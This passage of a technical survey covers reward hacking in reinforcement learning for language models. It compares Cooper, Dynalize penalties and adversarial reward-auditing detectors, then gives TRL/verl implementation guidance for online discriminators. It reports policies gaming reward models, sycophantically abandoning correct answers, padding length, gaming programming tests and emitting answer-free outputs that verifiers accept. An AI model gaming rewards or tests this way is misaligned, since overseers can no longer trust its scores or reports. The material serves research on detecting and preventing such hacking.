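The two solutions in a pair have a similar length and structure, so the reward model has to learn mainly from the errors. However, the policy's own exploits never become negatives. If the policy found a way to score well without giving a recognisable answer, the rule would reject the response and Cooper would not use it. Cooper can correct such a flaw in the reward model only indirectly, by training it to separate right from wrong in the policy's current style. GAD, by contrast, adds exploits to the discriminator's negatives as soon as they appear.

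### The collapse of the fixed reward model

The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues trained it on about 59,000 responses whose correctness the rule and a language model agreed on. It reached 89.4% accuracy on VerifyBench, compared with 79.9% for the rule. Ordinary reward models, which do not see a reference answer, were right about half the time.

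The researchers then trained two small policies on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, comparing Cooper with the rule alone and with a fixed copy of VerifyRM. With the fixed copy, the Qwen policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached about 58% and then collapsed around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

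| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (original model) | 74.10 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 54.57 |
| | Rule | 76.44 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 57.48 |
| | Fixed reward model | 30.78 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 29.17 |
| | Cooper | 77.02 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 58.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None (original model) | 50.39 | 29.58 | 6.41 | 38.50 |
| | Rule | 56.56 | 34.20 | 7.95 | 42.19 |
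| | Fixed reward model | 36.32 | 20.70 | 0.22 | 24.80 |
| | Cooper | 57.14 | 34.88 | 8.02 | 42.69 |

(The paper prints averages of 54.93 for the original Qwen model and 38.91 for the fixed reward model, but the individual scores give 54.57 and 29.17.)

On the Qwen policy, Cooper scored 0.54 points higher than the rule alone and almost 29 points higher than the fixed reward model. Retraining therefore turned a harmful reward into a useful one, but a developer who already has the rule gains little from the extra models. The researchers do not report repeated training runs, so the 0.54-point gain may be within normal variation between runs. When they rounded Cooper's reward to 0 or 1, to match the rule's, its lead over the rule shrank to 0.38 points.

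VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed close to 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, so the updates neither damaged the reward model nor made it noticeably more accurate. They prevented the collapse through some change that this benchmark did not measure.

### A fixed verifier that was not hacked

Hong and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a fundamental problem of static reward models. An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that whether it occurs depends on the reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier that outputs a verdict directly, and kept the verifier fixed. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of a reward based on GPT-4o's judgments, and performance did not collapse.

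In Hong and colleagues' tests, the same xVerify model had an accuracy of only 82.2% on VerifyBench, compared with 89.4% for VerifyRM, yet it resisted hacking and VerifyRM did not. The two experiments used different policies and training problems, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is a reason not to choose a reward model by benchmark accuracy alone.

Huang and colleagues saw the same mismatch in their own experiments. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On answers that the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Yet after about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. The original verifier showed no such failure and produced a better policy, with an average score of 57.3 instead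 of 55.6.

Both runs applied the rule first and used the learned verifier only to recheck answers the rule rejected. With the original verifier, this raised the policy's score by 2.3 points over the rule alone, without retraining.

The difference between VerifyRM and xVerify may come from the form of the reward. Once xVerify accepts an answer, the policy cannot gain more by changing it. VerifyRM gives a graded score, and GRPO can turn small score differences between accepted answers into full-sized updates. Rounding the fixed VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1 would test this, but Hong and colleagues tried rounding only with the updated version.

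### Penalties written during training

No program can check whether a counsellor's reply is good. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a preference-trained reward model for such tasks and correct it with a method called Dynalize:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the response triggers.

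Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that GRPO is reinforcing, and describes each one so that a judge can recognise it in a single response. Each flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts. After a check for duplicates, each round adds at most one flaw as a penalty. A smaller language model then judges every new response against the active penalties. The system drops a penalty when none of the responses sampled at a step trigger it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so the policy does not wait for it.

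One counselling penalty applies to replies that ask two or more separate questions, and another to replies that explain the science behind an exercise when the patient has not asked. If a reply that does both scores 1.4 before the penalties, they reduce its reward to 0.4, and training then favours a simpler reply that scores 0.8.

A penalty works only while some responses avoid the behaviour. If all 16 responses to a prompt trigger the penalty, GRPO cancels it out, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. When 60% of responses show the behaviour, almost every group contains at least one that doesn't, but at 99%, about 85% of groups contain no such response. The penalty therefore has to start before the behaviour becomes nearly universal.

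In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) had already trained a research agent with changing criteria and no preference reward model. At each step, a language model compares the agent's responses and writes new criteria, some of which penalise reward hacking. The system discards any criterion that gives every response to a prompt the same score. Keeping only the initial criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened during training.

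### Results in counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on each task. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the creative-writing one on readers' preferences between stories. To measure quality separately from the reward, they used MindEval, which rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

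| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone raised rewards but made responses worse, which is overoptimisation. Stopping that run at its best checkpoint would not have matched Dynalize, whose average late in training was higher on both tasks. Dynalize's counselling score also fell, from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the last step.

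Without penalties, a few habits spread to most responses. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread in the policy's reasoning, even though the reward model does not score it. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

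GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it could have favoured policies that followed its own advice. Two other language models therefore rated the same counselling conversations. At the end of training, they put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points, while GLM 5.2 put it ahead by 0.45. The paper does not report ratings by psychologists. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on the criterion for natural and unrepetitive communication, which many of the penalties target directly. Gains on the other four criteria were between 0.19 and 0.35.

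A fixed penalty also discourages occasional use as much as overuse. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the judge evaluates one conversation at a time, so it cannot measure how common the opening has become. A source-labelled discriminator, if retrained often enough, would instead move the policy towards using the opening as often as the experts do.

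### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

The penalties identify faults in the reward model, so Baldo and colleagues tried to correct those faults directly. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

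A policy trained on the new reward model alone still overoptimised. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while its reward kept increasing. Adding Dynalize again improved the results. Most of the penalties it found were new, but those for asking several questions in one reply and for needlessly restating the patient's words appeared on both lists. Retraining had therefore failed to remove some of the behaviours it was meant to correct.

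The reward model was retrained only once, before reinforcement learning began, so the result does not show how well repeated updates would work. Iterated RLHF, for example, kept improving for about three rounds. The choice of pairs may also have limited the benefit. Every preferred response had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could reinforce any faults the penalties had not yet covered.

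Giving the reward model more of the policy's behaviour to score did not prevent hacking either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. It could in principle have given repetitive replies lower scores, but MindEval scores still declined without penalties and stayed high with Dynalize.

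### A detector that scales down the reward

Dynalize can penalise an exploit only after the policy has started using it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits before the main training run. One policy searches for responses that a frozen reward model overrates, while a small classifier learns to recognise them from the reward model's hidden states. The researchers then freeze this detector and train a new policy on

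reward = reward model's score × (detector's probability that the response is genuine)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. Among responses with similarly high scores, the detector gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, these values reduce the reward to 79% and 4% of the original score. The detector can therefore make some mistakes and still remove most of the incentive to exploit the reward model.

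Like VARL's gate, this formula needs positive scores, so a developer using a Bradley–Terry reward model must first choose a zero point.

The researchers tested the method on sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length and gaming the tests in programming tasks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | SFT | PPO | PPO with retrained reward model | PPO with detector |
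|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Test-gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same exploits as the detector, so the last two columns compare two uses of similar data. Retraining removed much of the hacking, but the detector removed more and preserved the gain in programming. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the detector acting throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. But both models stayed frozen while the policy trained, so continuous correction cannot explain the difference. The detector may have done better because it trained in alternation with a policy trained to evade it, or because exploits are easier to detect when the same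 model doesn't also have to score quality.

The detector reduced some kinds of exploit more than others. When trained only on sycophancy, it cut response length from 347 to 178 tokens but reduced test-gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. A developer who does not know which exploits to expect therefore cannot rely on a detector trained on a single kind.

### What each correction depends on

| | Source of the judgment | What changes during policy training | What it can correct | What it needs |
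|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | A rule with a reference answer | The reward model | Errors about correctness | Problems with known answers, some of which the policy can solve |
| Dynalize | Language models | The list of penalties | Visible flaws that the reward model favours | A model that can describe the flaws and a judge that can recognise them |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A trained detector | Neither the reward model nor the detector | Exploits similar to those found beforehand | Access to the reward model's hidden states |

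Only Cooper can train the reward model to give a higher score to a good answer that it underrates. Dynalize and the detector can only lower a response's reward, so they don't help when the reward model scores an unusual but excellent reply too low. They can also miss a fault that looks like quality, such as a false claim in an otherwise helpful answer. Beigi and colleagues warn that their method may not correct faults in the preference data.

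The policy can also learn to exploit the outside judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having a stronger judge from another model family rescore the policy's responses during training. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes policies that satisfy the wording of written criteria while the overall quality of their responses falls. Dynalize limits the damage because its judge can only apply penalties. A policy that exploits the judge avoids a penalty, but it must still earn its reward from the reward model.

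Updating the criteria has a second purpose when they supply the whole reward. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that fixed criteria can be too strict for an untrained policy and too easy for a trained one, at which point they no longer distinguish between its responses, so it trains the criteria-writing model alongside the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates its criteria-writing model only when the policy's rewards have stopped distinguishing between responses, and resumes policy training when the criteria stop improving.

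The judge does not have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced their GPT-4.1 models with Qwen3-8B, the same model they had started training the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. But a language-model judge requires extra compute for every response, and Dynalize's processed about 100,000 responses in each 200-step run. The detector needs much less compute because it has at most 50 million parameters and uses hidden states that the reward model has already computed.

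## Building the training loop with TRL and verl

Open-source libraries already train pairwise reward models and run GRPO, but normally as separate jobs, with the reward model trained first. To retrain a discriminator online, a developer has to combine the two jobs so that each batch of responses trains both the discriminator and the policy. GAD and PARED are useful guides because both extend an existing library. Ye and colleagues built GAD with verl and released their code, while Wiliński and colleagues built PARED with TRL.

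### What the libraries supply

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. As Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced, version 1.0 came out in March 2026 with more than 75 training methods. The package page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, lists 1.12.0 as the newest release. Two of the library's components matter here:

- **`RewardTrainer`** trains a reward model on pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" responses. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, it adds the scalar head, applies the Bradley–Terry loss, and logs accuracy and the average margin between the two scores. For a source-labelled discriminator, the teacher's response goes in the "chosen" field and the policy's in the "rejected" field.
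- **`GRPOTrainer`** samples groups of responses, computes their advantages and updates the policy. Its manual, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, allows the reward to come from a saved reward model or from a Python function that the developer writes. (The manual describes the development version that followed release 1.6, so some option names may have changed.)

The custom reward function makes it possible to retrain the discriminator online, whereas a saved reward model passed directly to the trainer stays frozen. The function receives the prompts, the policy's responses and every other column of the dataset. If one column holds the teacher's responses, the function can pair them with the policy's and update the discriminator on those pairs before it returns scores.

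verl spreads each model over a group of processes called workers, which can run on many GPUs. GAD's generator takes the role of verl's policy model, and its discriminator takes the role of the reward model. A reward-model worker normally only computes scores, so for GAD it also needs gradients, an optimiser and access to the teacher's responses.

The two reference implementations make different choices at almost every point:

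| | GAD with verl | PARED with TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | A language model the size of the policy | A logistic regression with 44 weights and a constant |
| Discriminator's input | Prompt and full response | Eight features |
| Update | Bradley–Terry step on each new batch | Complete refit on initial data and recent batches |
| Reward | Raw score | log D |
| Updated first | Policy | Discriminator |

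When the teacher's token probabilities are available, TRL's `DistillationTrainer` can train the policy on them without a discriminator.

### What the developer has to add

The policy and the discriminator minimise different losses, so each needs its own optimiser and learning rate. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight. Creating a new `RewardTrainer` at each step would discard those averages and restart the learning-rate schedule. Using `RewardTrainer` only for the discriminator's warmup, then a few lines of custom code, is simpler. The `RewardTrainer` default learning rate of 0.0001 also needs changing, since GAD used 0.000001.

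At each step, GAD samples eight responses to each of 256 prompts and pairs each one with the teacher's response, which gives 2,048 new pairs. Passing these to the discriminator as ordinary pairs means processing 4,096 responses, because each teacher response appears eight times. Scoring each teacher response once and reusing the score reduces the total to 2,304.

`RewardTrainer` drops any pair in which either sequence exceeds 1,024 tokens, unless the developer raises this limit. GAD allows 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 1,536 for the response, so the limit should be at least 3,584. With the default, the discriminator would never train on the very long responses that are most important to penalise.

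The other danger is a difference in formatting. If the code takes the policy's responses as tokens, including the end-of-text token, but prepares the teacher's responses from plain text without it, the discriminator can identify the source from the last token alone. Its accuracy will reach 100% within a few steps, and its scores will be useless for ranking the policy's responses. A simple test is to score the same response through both paths before training, with dropout (random switching-off of parts of the network) disabled. The two scores should be identical.

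**Weight synchronisation.** Most training systems generate text with a separate, faster program such as vLLM, which holds its own copy of the policy. TRL keeps this copy up to date and, by default, corrects for small differences between the probabilities that the two programs compute. If a separate server runs the discriminator, the developer must send it the discriminator's new weights after each update. Otherwise, the server keeps using the old weights, and the reward stays frozen without anyone noticing. The developer can detect this by scoring the same response before and after an update, since the score should change.

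PARED avoids the problem by keeping its large model, Gemma, fixed. Gemma rates responses on a vLLM server, and the part that changes is a regression small enough to refit inside the training program.

**Joint checkpoints.** A restart needs the policy, the discriminator, both optimiser states, any replay pool and the position in the dataset, all from the same step. A discriminator from an earlier step would be scoring a newer policy than the one it was trained against. PARED must also save its topic model, because a newly fitted one could number the topics differently and make the saved weights meaningless.

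A full checkpoint of two 14-billion-parameter models, including weights and optimiser states, takes about 390 GB, so saving one every 50 steps for 2,400 steps would take about 19 TB. Keeping the full state for only the latest one or two checkpoints, and just the policy's weights for the rest, avoids most of this storage.

### One complete step

The pseudocode below uses GAD's batch size, sampling temperature and KL weight, but updates the discriminator first. It leaves out the replay pool, which would replace some of the new pairs with old ones in step 3.

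```python
# policy and disc are separate models with separate optimisers.
prompts, teacher = next(data)      # 256 prompts and saved teacher responses

# 1. SAMPLE eight responses to each prompt from the current policy.
responses, old_logp = generate(policy, prompts, n=8, temperature=0.8)

# 2. BUILD PAIRS. The teacher's response is always the positive.
t = disc(prompts, teacher)         # 256 x 1 scores
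s = disc(prompts, responses)       # 256 x 8 scores
margin = t - s                     # 2,048 pairs
log("accuracy before update", mean(margin > 0))

# 3. UPDATE THE DISCRIMINATOR with the Bradley-Terry loss.
disc_loss = mean(-log_sigmoid(margin))
disc_opt.zero_grad()
disc_loss.backward()
disc_opt.step()

# 4. SCORE the new responses. No gradient passes into the policy.
with no_grad():
    reward = disc(prompts, responses)

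# 5. COMPUTE ADVANTAGES within each prompt's group of eight.
spread = std(reward, per_prompt=True)
log("spread within groups", mean(spread))
adv = (reward - mean(reward, per_prompt=True)) / (spread + 0.0001)

# 6. UPDATE THE POLICY with the clipped GRPO objective.
ratio = exp(logp(policy, responses) - old_logp)      # one per token
gain = minimum(ratio * adv, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * adv)
policy_loss = -mean(gain - 0.001 * kl(policy, reference))
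policy_opt.zero_grad()
policy_loss.backward()
policy_opt.step()

copy_weights(policy, generator)    # ready for the next step
```

In practice, the batch is too large to process at once, so the program works through it in smaller pieces and adds up the gradients before each optimiser step.

With TRL, `GRPOTrainer` handles steps 1, 5 and 6, and the developer's function handles the rest:

```python
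def discriminator_reward(prompts, completions, teacher, split, **kwargs):
    if split[0] == "train":
        update_discriminator(prompts, teacher, completions)
    return score(prompts, completions)
```

`teacher` and `split` are columns of the dataset. `split` is needed because TRL also computes rewards during evaluation, and the discriminator should not train on the evaluation prompts. On several GPUs, each process calls the reward function with its own share of the responses. The processes must average the discriminator's gradients, or each will end up with a different discriminator.

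The number of policy updates per batch also matters. GAD's policy took one optimiser step on each batch of 256 prompts. Splitting the batch into four smaller ones would give the policy four steps for every discriminator update, making the overshooting seen in the earlier two-style example more likely.

### Which model to update first

GAD's published algorithm updates the policy using the existing discriminator's scores, then trains the discriminator on the same responses. Ma and colleagues, who added the replay pool, train the discriminator first, then score the responses with the updated version. PARED also refits its discriminator before scoring.

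GAD updates the policy before the discriminator, so each correction comes one step late. If the policy discovers an exploit at step 100, the discriminator that scores it has trained only on responses up to step 99, so the exploit may be reinforced once before the discriminator learns from it. In a run with about 1,600 adversarial steps, this delay should matter little unless a single policy update is large.

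Updating the discriminator first removes the delay, but the discriminator then scores responses it has just been trained to score lower. This training pushes higher-scoring responses down more strongly. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two policy responses score 1.5 and −1. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two policy scores down with strengths of σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and σ(−3) = 0.05, so the push is about eight times as strong on the better response. One small update only narrows the gap between them, and GRPO's normalisation largely restores it. Many updates on the same batch could reverse the ranking.

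This is less of a concern for PARED. Once its 30-step window is full, the newest batch and its matching demonstrations carry only about 5% of the total weight in the refit, and a regression with 45 numbers cannot memorise individual responses. The small weight on each new batch also makes PARED react more gradually to a new exploit.

GAD's order lets large systems run the policy and discriminator updates at the same time on separate GPUs, because neither update depends on the other once the old discriminator has scored the responses. To get this order in the TRL function above, a developer can compute the scores, update the discriminator, and then return those same scores.

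No experiment here compares the two update orders. Ma and colleagues describe their GAD baseline as their own algorithm without old negatives, so it presumably also updates the discriminator first. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of the pool of old negatives, but their baseline may use a different update order from the original GAD.

### What normalisation hides and amplifies

Since GRPO rescales the scores within each group, changes in their overall level or scale don't affect the policy. This helps when the discriminator keeps changing, but it makes the average reward a poor measure of progress.

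The same rescaling turns near-ties into full-sized updates. TRL logs the share of groups whose scores have a standard deviation of exactly zero, to help detect groups with no useful differences. That works for a verifier, which often gives every response in a group the same reward. A neural discriminator almost never gives identical scores, so the logged share can stay near zero even when all the differences are noise. The spread logged in step 5 is more useful for a discriminator.

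Numerical precision can create such differences. Most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that, between 4 and 8, can represent only multiples of 1/32. Scores of 5.01 and 5.02 would become 5.00 and 5.03, tripling the gap. Ma and colleagues kept their discriminator in 32-bit precision, which avoids this problem, but they do not say why they chose it. `RewardTrainer` also loads models in 32-bit precision by default.

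One of TRL's two alternatives to dividing by each group's own standard deviation is `scale_rewards="batch"`, which still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The two groups in the first section had scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, and of 0.312, 0.304, 0.302 and 0.294. Ordinary GRPO gives the best response in each group an advantage of 1.41. If the two groups form a batch, its standard deviation is 0.45 and the advantages become 1.99 and 0.02, so the nearly tied second group has almost no influence.

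But batch scaling can distort the advantages from a Bradley–Terry discriminator, because the constant in its scores can differ between prompts. If the second group's scores were all 5 points higher, the batch's standard deviation would rise to 2.54 and the first group's best advantage would fall to 0.35, although no response had become better or worse. Returning the policy's score minus the teacher's score for the same prompt solves this, because the constant cancels.

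The other option, `scale_rewards=False`, skips the division, as VARL does. It works better with VARL's bounded reward than with a raw score, which can grow as the discriminator becomes more confident.

### What to log

The discriminator's own scores cannot show whether the policy is improving, so the log needs measures that do not depend on them.

| Quantity | Sign of trouble | Likely problem | First remedy |
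|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator accuracy on new pairs, before its update | Close to 100% | A formatting clue, or a discriminator too far ahead of the policy | Check the formatting, then lower the discriminator's learning rate or skip some updates |
| | Repeatedly below 50% | The discriminator has fallen behind | Give it more updates, or slow the policy |
| AUC on held-out expert responses | Well below 0.5 | The policy has overshot the experts | Retrain on recent responses and look for the property that changed |
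| Spread of scores within groups | Shrinks towards zero while updates stay large | GRPO is amplifying noise | Use batch scaling, or stop |
| Response length compared with the teacher's | Keeps rising | A length shortcut | Check that long responses reach the discriminator, then control length separately |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Sudden jump | Policy updates are too large | Lower the policy's learning rate or raise the KL weight |
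| Entropy of the policy's tokens | Steady fall | Responses are becoming repetitive | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Accuracy on pairs with responses from much earlier in training | Falls | The discriminator is forgetting old mistakes | Add or enlarge a replay pool |
| Independent judge or verifier on fixed prompts | Falls while the discriminator's scores for the policy rise | Reward hacking | Stop, and restart from the best checkpoint with a corrected discriminator |

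High discriminator accuracy alone is no reason to intervene. It averaged about 90% in the runs by Ma and colleagues, and the policies still improved. High accuracy becomes a problem when the scores no longer separate the policy's own responses from one another. A low AUC is also ambiguous, so the developer should check it against response length and the judge's verdicts.

The KL weight is worth checking before the run starts because `GRPOTrainer` sets it to zero by default and then does not log the KL divergence. Even a weight as small as GAD's 0.001 makes the trainer log the divergence, but it requires an extra pass through the reference model.

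The average length can hide a group of very long responses, so TRL also logs the longest response and the share that reached the limit. The loss formula, and not only the discriminator, can also make responses longer. The original GRPO formula divides each response's loss by its length, so each token in a bad 1,400-token response gets only a seventh of the penalty that each token in an equally bad 200-token response gets. TRL's default loss does not divide by each response's length, and its `dr_grpo` option divides by a constant to remove this bias completely.

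The judge should be a different model from any that supplies the reward. A small sample is enough if the judge's purpose is to catch failures. With 100 prompts and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect GAD's typical gains of one or two points, but it would reveal a collapse as large as the one in PARED's frozen run. A developer who uses these results to choose a checkpoint needs different prompts, and preferably another judge, for the final test.

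### Memory and computing time

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With AdamW and the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimiser state, compared with 2 bytes in a frozen model. For a policy and a discriminator with 14 billion parameters each, this gives:

| | Frozen reward model | Discriminator retrained online |
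|---|---|---|
| Policy | 224 GB | 224 GB |
| Reference model | 28 GB | 28 GB |
| Reward model or discriminator | 28 GB | 224 GB |
| Total | 280 GB | 476 GB |

These estimates exclude activations and the separate copy of the policy that generates text. Training the discriminator entirely in 32-bit precision also takes about 16 bytes per parameter, but it is slower and its activations take more memory.

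Ye and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter policy in about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. The GPUs have 80 GB of memory each, or 1,280 GB in total, which is enough for both models. The run's roughly 2,400 steps averaged 45 seconds each, although the adversarial steps probably took longer than the warmup steps because they required the policy to generate eight responses per prompt. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1,440, excluding the teacher's responses and any failed attempts. Ma and colleagues trained their 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies on one machine with eight H200 GPUs.

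Retraining the discriminator increases the number of operations by roughly half. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. With a frozen reward model of the same size as the policy, each response token takes about 12 operations per parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 each for the reference and reward models, and 6 to train the policy. Training the discriminator adds 6 for each policy token and a little more for the teacher's responses. Running time should increase by a smaller proportion, because generation produces one token at a time, uses GPUs inefficiently and is often the main bottleneck.

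The extra memory is harder to provide for larger policies. Hugging Face's example for a 72-billion-parameter policy uses four machines with eight GPUs each for training and a fifth machine for generation. A trainable discriminator of the same size would need about 1,150 GB more, which is nearly all the memory of two more eight-GPU machines with 80 GB per GPU.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can greatly reduce these requirements. It freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, called an adapter, which usually contain well under a tenth as many parameters. PARED trained its policy this way. In principle, one frozen copy of the SFT model could serve as the policy with one adapter, the discriminator with another and the reference model with neither. For 14 billion parameters, the shared copy takes 28 GB, and the adapters and their optimiser states add comparatively little. If the discriminator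 uses an adapter, the developer must configure TRL to train the new scalar head, or the head will keep its random initial weights.

Ye and colleagues did not test adapters for GAD's discriminator, so using them might reduce its accuracy. A small discriminator like PARED's uses even less memory, but its features must be computed separately. With four responses to each of 16 prompts, Gemma must produce 128 ratings per training step, and the policy cannot be updated until they are finished.
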